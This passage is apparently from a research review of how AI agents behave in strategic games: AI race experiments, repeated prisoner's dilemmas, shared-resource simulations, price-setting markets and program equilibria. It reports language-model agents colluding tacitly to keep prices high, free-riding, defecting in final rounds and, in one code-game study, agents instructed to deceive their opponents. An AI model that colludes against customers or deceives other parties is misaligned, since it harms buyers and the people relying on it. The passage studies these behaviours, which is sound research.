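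A bounty tempts regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. A vigilant incentive costs the government money even when nothing goes wrong, and it may discourage firms from becoming regulators if one missed violation could ruin them. A public rating that rewarded regulators for the number of violations they reported would work like a bounty, even if the government paid nothing.

### People playing the race

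These models predict how behaviour changes with risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested these predictions with people. It recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Participants played in anonymous pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round they chose safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that participant earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

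The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback equalled the treatment's maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. In the treatment with a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. The loser kept its round payoffs and faced no risk.

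Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants acted unsafely 56.4 per cent of the time at the higher risk and 55.8 per cent at the lower. Their choices in an earlier task, where they picked one of six gambles, did not predict how they played.

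The researchers later added a treatment with a maximum risk of only 10 per cent. Participants in it acted unsafely 64.0 per cent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference from the other two groups. However, South Africans made up 69 per cent of the new group and only 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk, and the difference was no longer significant when the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

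The researchers then explored what else might explain people's choices. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to choose unsafely after their rival had done so. For a participant who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. This could mean that people match their rivals, or that some pairs were less careful from the start. When the analysis allowed for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

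The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had been safe in the previous round, falling one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to 57 per cent. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices. The estimates suggest the opposite effect for participants who had just been unsafe: those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to a rival's last choice than that falling behind makes them reckless.

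Neither pattern was among the registered predictions, so a new experiment needs to confirm both. It could pair participants with programmed rivals that choose at random. If participants still chose less safely after a rival made an unsafe choice, the rival's choice would have to be the cause.

The evolutionary model of this game predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. It includes players who are always safe, players who are always unsafe, and two kinds that copy their rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With strong imitation, the model predicts unsafe choices 99 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98 per cent at 60 per cent and 2 per cent at 90 per cent. The researchers could match people's behaviour only by setting the strength of imitation, β, at 0.01 and having players often try strategies at random. At that β, a player who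 earns 50 units less than another copies the higher earner only 62 per cent of the time. Because its players choose almost at random, the model will predict a middling amount of unsafe play in many games, so the match is only weak support for it.

The prediction for a 90 per cent risk also depends on an odd rule, that only the winner faces the risk of a setback. If both players are always unsafe, each expects only 6.8 units because a setback is so likely. A player who loses on purpose, by being safe in the first round and unsafe from then on, stays half a step behind, avoids the setback and expects 16.6.

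### Language models playing the race

A month after the human experiment, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared people with seven language models playing the same game. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three small Gemini models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model produced 60 sequences of play from 30 two-player races.

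Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. People were unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and the Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table shows how often players were unsafe, with the figures for people starting from the second round.

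| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, acting unsafely in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

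People's play also varied much more than most models' did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the common patterns, so a model can match people's average without reproducing how they play.

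The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the gap in the race was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano. Even the predictions for people were only slightly better than chance.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the larger games, in 180 races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, as one might expect it to from the evolutionary model, in which more competitors make unsafe development spread more easily. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, so this isn't a clean test.

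In these larger games, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent of the time when it was last. The pattern reversed when the researchers told the model that the executive it represented was inclined to take risks. Leaders then made unsafe choices 63 per cent of the time and players in last place 50 per cent. One likely reason is that unsafe choices move a player forward, so the leaders tend to be the players who were already less careful. This makes it hard to tell from race position whether falling behind causes players to take risks, and the same problem arises when studying people.

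Descriptions of the executive had a far larger effect than race position. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitude to risk, measured by the gambles, made almost no difference. The comparison is uneven because the gambles measured a trait people already had, while the description worked as an instruction.

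It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this mainly on another model, Alibaba's small, open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but could work out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Its play also depended on which letter stood for safe development, which should not matter. Changing the story around the game could change its choices when the letter was P, but not when it was Q. Much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5, may not fail in these ways, but without the same tests nobody can tell whether a model's choice was a strategy or a mistake.

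### From the game to real laboratories

Both experiments include the contest between developers but not the shared hazard, since a setback hurts only the winner. They therefore can't show how people or models would act if one player's carelessness could ruin everyone. They also can't show whether competition made players less careful, because every player had at least one rival. Testing this would require some participants to develop the same technology alone.

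Participants also risked only about £2 in the race, whereas the head of a laboratory has to answer to a board, investors and regulators, and can talk to rivals. These differences could make real developers either more or less careful, so the 56 per cent rate of unsafe choices cannot be used to estimate how often real companies act unsafely.

Experiments like these are more useful for testing rules that work well in the models. Researchers could let some pairs of players make binding promises, keep players in other pairs from seeing their rivals' moves for several rounds, and see which pairs stay safe. If binding promises did not help even in a simple game with clear rules, there would be less reason to expect them to work between companies. Success would justify trying them in a harder setting, with several players and a shared danger.

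The results for language models matter most if companies let AI agents make some of their development decisions. A short description of an imaginary executive was enough to move some models from almost always choosing safely to almost always choosing unsafely. A company that delegated such decisions would therefore have to test the agent with the exact instructions it planned to use, and retest it after any change to them.

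## How AI agents behave when they share a resource or a market

Companies also let AI agents make decisions that affect other companies' agents, such as what to buy, how much to bid and what price to charge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways these interactions can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two robots from one warehouse block the same doorway. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they would all gain from it. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.

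Making each agent faithful to its owner would not prevent conflict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that serve their owners perfectly will both defect. Cooperative agents can also do harm, because the same disposition that protects a shared fishery could lead sellers to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### Repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested five language models in 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each. In every round, a model read the rules and the results so far, then chose between two options labelled with letters. GPT-4, the strongest of the five, earned 85 per cent of the most it could have earned under ideal conditions. It earned 99 per cent in games where both players wanted the same outcome, and 87 per cent in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

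In one study's main prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got 0. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a scripted opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, scoring 90 points instead of the 72 it would have scored by continuing to cooperate.

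Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 selfish and unforgiving, but their scores support "unforgiving" better than "selfish". Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated throughout and earned 80 points, although it could have earned 100 by defecting. A player using the grim trigger, who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, would do the same. This strategy works well until somebody defects by accident, after which two such players earn 5 points a round instead of 8. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

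GPT-4 did worse in a game like the one about two friends who prefer different coffee shops. The players got nothing unless they chose the same option, in which case the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. People often solve this game by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against an opponent that alternated, so they matched in only half of the ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns. It coordinated better, including with human players, when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

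In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Average cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After it defected | In the last round |
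|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once, and 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a repeated game. In a repeated game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine, but never in round ten, the last round, when its opponent could no longer punish it.

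Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, because it often cooperated in the last round. A simpler possible explanation is that it copied its opponent's previous move, which would lead it to cooperate in the last round whenever the opponent had cooperated in the round before, regardless of whether the game was about to end.

The averages also depend on the opponents. The nine most capable models met only scripted opponents, with a single trial in each setting, while the other 16 also played one another. A model that responds as Claude Opus 4.6 does would cooperate about 84 per cent of the time if its opponents cooperated in nine rounds out of ten, but 49 per cent of the time if they cooperated in half the rounds. This makes the ranking of models that reciprocate uncertain. GPT-5-nano's low rate is more certain because it defected whatever its opponent did.

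Cooperation changed a great deal between versions of a model, falling from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini and rising from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects about twice as often, because defection rose from 50 to 94 per cent. Affonso warns of a 33-fold increase, which is incorrect. A doubling could still ruin a relationship between two firms' purchasing agents, without either firm having decided on the change.

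### Fisheries, pastures and rivers

In these games, a player deals with one opponent at a time, whereas in GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, then all the catches become public and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

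The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they catch the last fish. Each agent ends with 32 tons, compared with 120 from taking 10 a month for a year. The other two versions use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to produce when production pollutes a river.

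Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each of three versions. The resource lasted the full year in eight of the 15 runs with GPT-4o, seven with Claude 3 Opus and six with GPT-4-turbo. With most smaller models it never lasted the year, and many used it up in the first month. These 2024 survival rates are not a guide to current agents, because the models are now old.

Talking helped the agents conserve the resource. Among the four models with the best survival rates, agents that could not talk tended to overuse the resource by 22 per cent. Agents that could talk usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. The limit was not binding, but every agent saw the catches each month and could respond, unlike in a game played once.

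Some of the apparent greed was probably miscalculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked individual models, outside any group, how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that calculated the sustainable amount more accurately also sustained the resource for longer. In another test, the researchers told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and groups survived four months longer on average. They attribute the improvement to the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the statement also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning.

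Selfishness did lower the survival rate, from 53 to 33 per cent, when the researchers introduced it on purpose. They added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to establish a norm. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to show restraint.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a later version of the fishery in which five agents could write their own rules to penalise large catches, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were abundant, writing their own rules added 22.5 percentage points to the share of runs in which all five survived. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five. No fishing rule could then have kept everyone alive, so the result fits the requirement that every player must want to join an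 agreement.

### Do reasoning models contribute less?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game of 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6, so with all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned only 0.23 to its giver. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment removed 3 from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target 1.

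Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and o1-preview gave 9.2, compared with 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave 18.3. In one explanation, o1-mini described free-riding as the best strategy for personal gain, which is correct in a group without punishment.

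These models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the difference. A better test compares one model with and without reasoning. In Affonso's data, the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without its reasoning mode and 26.5 per cent with it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results, o3-mini gave more as its reasoning effort rose, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some reasoning models free-ride and that better reasoning does not by itself make an agent cooperative.

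To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse. Rewards may be enough among agents that already want to cooperate, but punishment is the stronger deterrent. A free-rider in a full group gains about 15 tokens by giving nothing, but it would lose 18 if each of the other six members spent one token on punishing it.

### How prices rise without an agreement

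Sellers in a market face a similar temptation, but their customers benefit when cooperation fails. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, each of which pays 1 to make a unit. If all four compete, they charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per period. If they all charged the monopoly price of 2.05, they would earn 0.20 each. But a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, and the others' earnings would fall to 0.08 each.

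This is a prisoner's dilemma among the sellers, and repetition can sustain cooperation in it. Under Lee's demand formula, a seller undercutting the monopoly price does best by charging about 1.61. The grim trigger would then support the monopoly price if the discount factor δ were at least 0.56. Pricing software can easily meet this condition because it may change prices every day, which makes the next round almost as valuable as the present one. It can also detect a rival's public price immediately. Developers who promise to slow down have neither such frequent rounds nor an immediate way to detect a rival's defection.

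Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn such behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation here is the set of prices that the sellers charged recently. After each round, the program updates one entry:

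new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation),

where α is the speed of learning. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest value, and occasionally it tries a random one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.95 and both sellers have been charging a high price. Keeping that price yields a profit of 1 and leads to a situation worth 10, so the entry for keeping it moves towards 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5. Undercutting yields 2, but if the rival responds with low prices, the next situation is worth only 7, and the entry for undercutting moves towards 2 + 0.95 × 7 = 8.65. The program therefore learns to keep the price high, although nobody told it to collude and it has no concept of a cartel.

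In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, two such programs usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This punishment is more forgiving than the grim trigger. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

The punishment is the important evidence, because high prices alone can result from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which programs with no memory also kept output low, even though they couldn't remember a rival's price cut and so couldn't punish it. Lee cites later work showing that programs can appear to collude because they have explored too few prices. Customers pay the same in either case. The difference matters because better software would correct poor learning but might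 learn to collude faster.

Q-learning is also very slow. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and at one price a day, 300,000 rounds would take about 820 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but this would help only if the simulation resembled its market.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. The agents could not communicate and did not know whether their rival was a person or a machine. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, but one repeated this aim and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. The prompt that repeated the profit aim led to higher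 prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A version of the paper revised in August 2026 reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

The agents wrote down plans between periods, and some of these mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The plans therefore had some effect on prices, which researchers could not have assumed without a test because a model's stated reasons may not affect what it does.

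Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which they interpret as reward and punishment. But the response was small: with the prompt that led to higher prices, their estimates imply that an agent would eventually respond to a lasting cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by about 0.02. If both began at the monopoly price, the seller that cut first would end up earning about 10 per cent more. Punishment this weak would not deter a seller that understood it, although the agents might react more strongly to a large cut than these averages suggest. The high prices in this experiment may result more from the fear of a price war than from actual punishment.

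To test what happens when sellers use different models, Lee gave the four sellers inexpensive models from four providers, in 11 combinations, and ran each combination 20 times. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72 per cent when they all used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent when they all used a DeepSeek model. Sellers that all used GPT-5-nano captured none, but only because they priced above the monopoly level and drove customers away. A regulator looking only at profits would not have noticed that this market had the highest prices.

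Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Only the market with one seller from each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini set the highest prices, while the Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five, so high prices again survived without much punishment. A rival can exploit a seller like this, but customers gain little if the rival undercuts it by only a few cents.

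AI agents can also collude by dividing a market instead of fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which two language models selling two products did this, again without communicating.

Evidence from real markets is about older kinds of software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that in places with two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Better forecasting alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped a single adopter. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have begun to use generative AI in pricing, so evidence on language models may follow.

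### Wording, familiar games and identical copies

All these experiments measure a model together with its instructions. GPT-4 mostly stayed unforgiving when Akata and colleagues relabelled the options, changed their order and added cover stories, but one remark about mistakes changed its behaviour. The prompt's language can also matter. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin in some pairings. Affonso planned to vary the story, goal and personality in the prompt but did not do so on a large scale, so the evidence for the wide gap between models comes mainly from one style of prompt.

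Models' training data also includes textbooks that explain the prisoner's dilemma at length, and its payoffs can be recognised even under neutral labels. A model that defects in the last round may be reproducing the textbook answer, and might not act the same way towards a supplier whose contract was about to end. Researchers could test this by presenting the same payoffs as an unfamiliar business problem. Fish and colleagues also worry that models might learn to keep prices high from published research and court cases about collusion. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular documents reliably enough to check this.

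A company can't reliably predict how a model will behave in one game from how it behaved in another. GPT-5-nano was the most careful model in the AI race game, but it almost never cooperated in Affonso's tests and overpriced in Lee's market. Different settings may explain part of this variation.

Most of the groups were also small and uniform. GovSim used five copies of one model and removed randomness from their answers. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used the same model for every member of a team so that differences in ability would not affect the results. But copies with similar information tend to hold back or overfish together, while in a mixed population one agent can exploit the rest, as the greedy newcomer did. Real markets may contain thousands of agents from many providers, and these experiments provide little evidence about groups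 of that size.

### Why competition law struggles

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements, so two petrol stations that watch each other's prices and each decide not to start a price war generally break no law. Economists call this tacit collusion. People find it hard to sustain among more than a few sellers, which has limited the harm. Software that could sustain it among four or more sellers would make this gap in the law much more important.

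A court might find no agreement between pricing agents, since they exchanged only public prices, and no bad intention either. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said no. Several merchants could each accept this assurance in good faith and still end up charging high prices. Banning suspicious instructions would not help much, because the prompt that raised prices most was only an instruction to pursue long-run profit.

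A regulator could try to prohibit the outcome instead, but would need to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula. In a real market, a high price may also reflect high costs or strong demand.

It is also unclear who should be liable. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised the price but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which followed it. A rule that punished the price leader would penalize Gemini's user and let the users of DeepSeek and Claude keep most of the gain. None of these users had chosen their agent's role, and the companies that trained the models had not set the prices.

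Officials have begun to hold firms responsible for understanding the pricing software they use. In remarks in 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a firm must understand how its pricing technology works. That gives firms a reason to test their agents, but parallel pricing still does not count as an agreement by itself. Under current law, AI developers that openly agreed to pause for safety could face more legal risk than sellers whose agents keep prices high without an agreement.

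## How AI agents can bind themselves, and rules for groups of them

Agents can respond to each other's past moves in a repeated game, but not in a game played once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four such one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and every model defected throughout. A person in this position can only promise to cooperate, whereas a software agent's owner can show the other side the procedure by which it will decide, or the agent can hand the decision to a program that nobody can overrule later. These abilities make threats and cartel agreements credible as well as promises to cooperate.

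### A program that reads its opponent

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the text of the other program and then cooperates or defects. Suppose the payoffs are those of the first prisoner's dilemma above: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for its victim. One program a player could submit is:

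```
read the other program's text
if it is identical to this program's text: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both cooperate and each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects, and the player that switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

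A program can compare another program's text with its own, because programmers know how to write code that reproduces itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that the rules must cover programs that never finish running, for example by counting them as defecting.

The scheme is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the two programs defect against each other. Two companies whose engineers wrote the same rule independently would get 1 each instead of 3. To cooperate, they would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

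### Cooperation by proof and by simulation

Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a fix in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so an opponent can get at most 3, whatever its code.

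It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument that they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this much from FairBot's code.
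3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that defects unless it can prove, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is high enough. The paper also describes pairs of programs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and pairs that do the reverse. One open question was how the program fares against one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled it with a computer-checked proof. Since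 these short programs puzzled specialists for years, a company's lawyers would struggle to predict what longer ones would do.

The other fix is to simulate the opponent's program, but if each program simulates the other, the simulations never end. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it copies that choice. At ε = 0.05, this takes about 20 levels on average.

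The drawback is that a defector sometimes goes unpunished. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2 at ε = 0.05, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, no program can gain by defecting, even part of the time, if ε is at most one third. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Oesterheld proved that these simulation-based programs correspond to strategies in a repeated game. The probability 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor, and copying the simulated move to copying the opponent's last move.

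This method is harder to use in larger groups. With three players, each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other two. At ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations usually grows without limit. Raising ε above one half would stop this growth, but the programs would then cooperate outright so often that a player could gain by defecting.

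### Language models as readers

Early attempts to have programs analyse each other went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time. It still scored 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

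This accuracy would be enough to sustain cooperation between honest programs. Suppose two agents each cooperate if they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each misjudges 12 per cent of the time. Each expects a payoff of 2.87. An agent that always defects expects only 1.48, because the other agent identifies it correctly 88 per cent of the time. But the 239 strategies came from a public library, and nobody wrote them to mislead a reader. A program written to deceive would get a higher payoff than an honest one if it fooled the other agent more than 47 per cent of the time.

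Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested deception. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, saw their opponent's program, and rewrote their own, repeating this process ten times. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to the others. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, it could end up all cooperative or all deceptive. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff came to dominate the population.

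These results are weaker evidence about the effects of reading code than they seem, because only the early programs relied heavily on the opponent's code. Later ones mostly responded to the opponent's moves, as players can in any repeated game.

Glass's game has no repeated rounds, and its strategies are short documents in plain language instead of computer code. One player, the dictator, either keeps 60 units or splits them equally with the other. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass entered nine strategies, and each played both roles against all nine. The winning strategy shared with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last.

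The payoffs favoured this result. Glass assumed that extra units are worth less the more a player has, so a dictator who shared gave up 0.68 while the recipient gained 3.43. A strategy that shared with five others therefore still gained overall if this led just one of them to share back.

The result also depended on the judge, which was a language model. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, "share if the other would share" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Nothing in the documents determines which outcome is correct, and the judge chose sharing. Two other models agreed with at least 96 per cent of the first judge's decisions, so the choice was not peculiar to one model, though all three may lean towards generous readings.

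### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

In each of these experiments, the researchers ran the programs or applied the documents that players submitted. Outside a laboratory, an owner could show one program and run another. A marketplace that both sides trust could prevent this by collecting the programs, locking them and running them itself. A sealed processor of the kind proposed for monitoring AI chips might be used to verify which program had run. Locking the programs matters as much as showing them, because an owner could otherwise rewrite a program later, as Anthropic rewrote its safety policy.

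A language model is hard to show to the other side because nobody can read its weights like a program, and the owner would also have to disclose its instructions, memory and tools. It is more practical for the model to write a short program that makes the decision, as Kimi K2 did, and for the other side to read that. The program's decision must then be final. This is feasible for a bid or a payment, because the marketplace can hold the money in advance, but not for a promise to keep a secret or stop a line of research, which no program can carry out on its owner's behalf.

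### Conditional commitments and threats

Programs are one example of a conditional commitment device, which chooses a player's move according to the device the other player has chosen. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) ask how much such devices could achieve in principle. Their example is a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, so each spouse does best to hire a flexible one.

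They proved that for any two-player game with a finite number of moves, there is a set of devices that can bring about every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. Players choose whether to use a device, and the game does not have to be repeated.

One of their examples shows how the devices work. Two players each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. Fighting is dominant, but a fair lottery for the 10 would be worth an average of 5 to each player. Each player therefore submits a device that names the lottery and contains a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The first player wins if the result is below one half. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, so the first player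 wins. If a player picks its number at random, the other can't bias the result. If the devices name different lotteries, both players fight.

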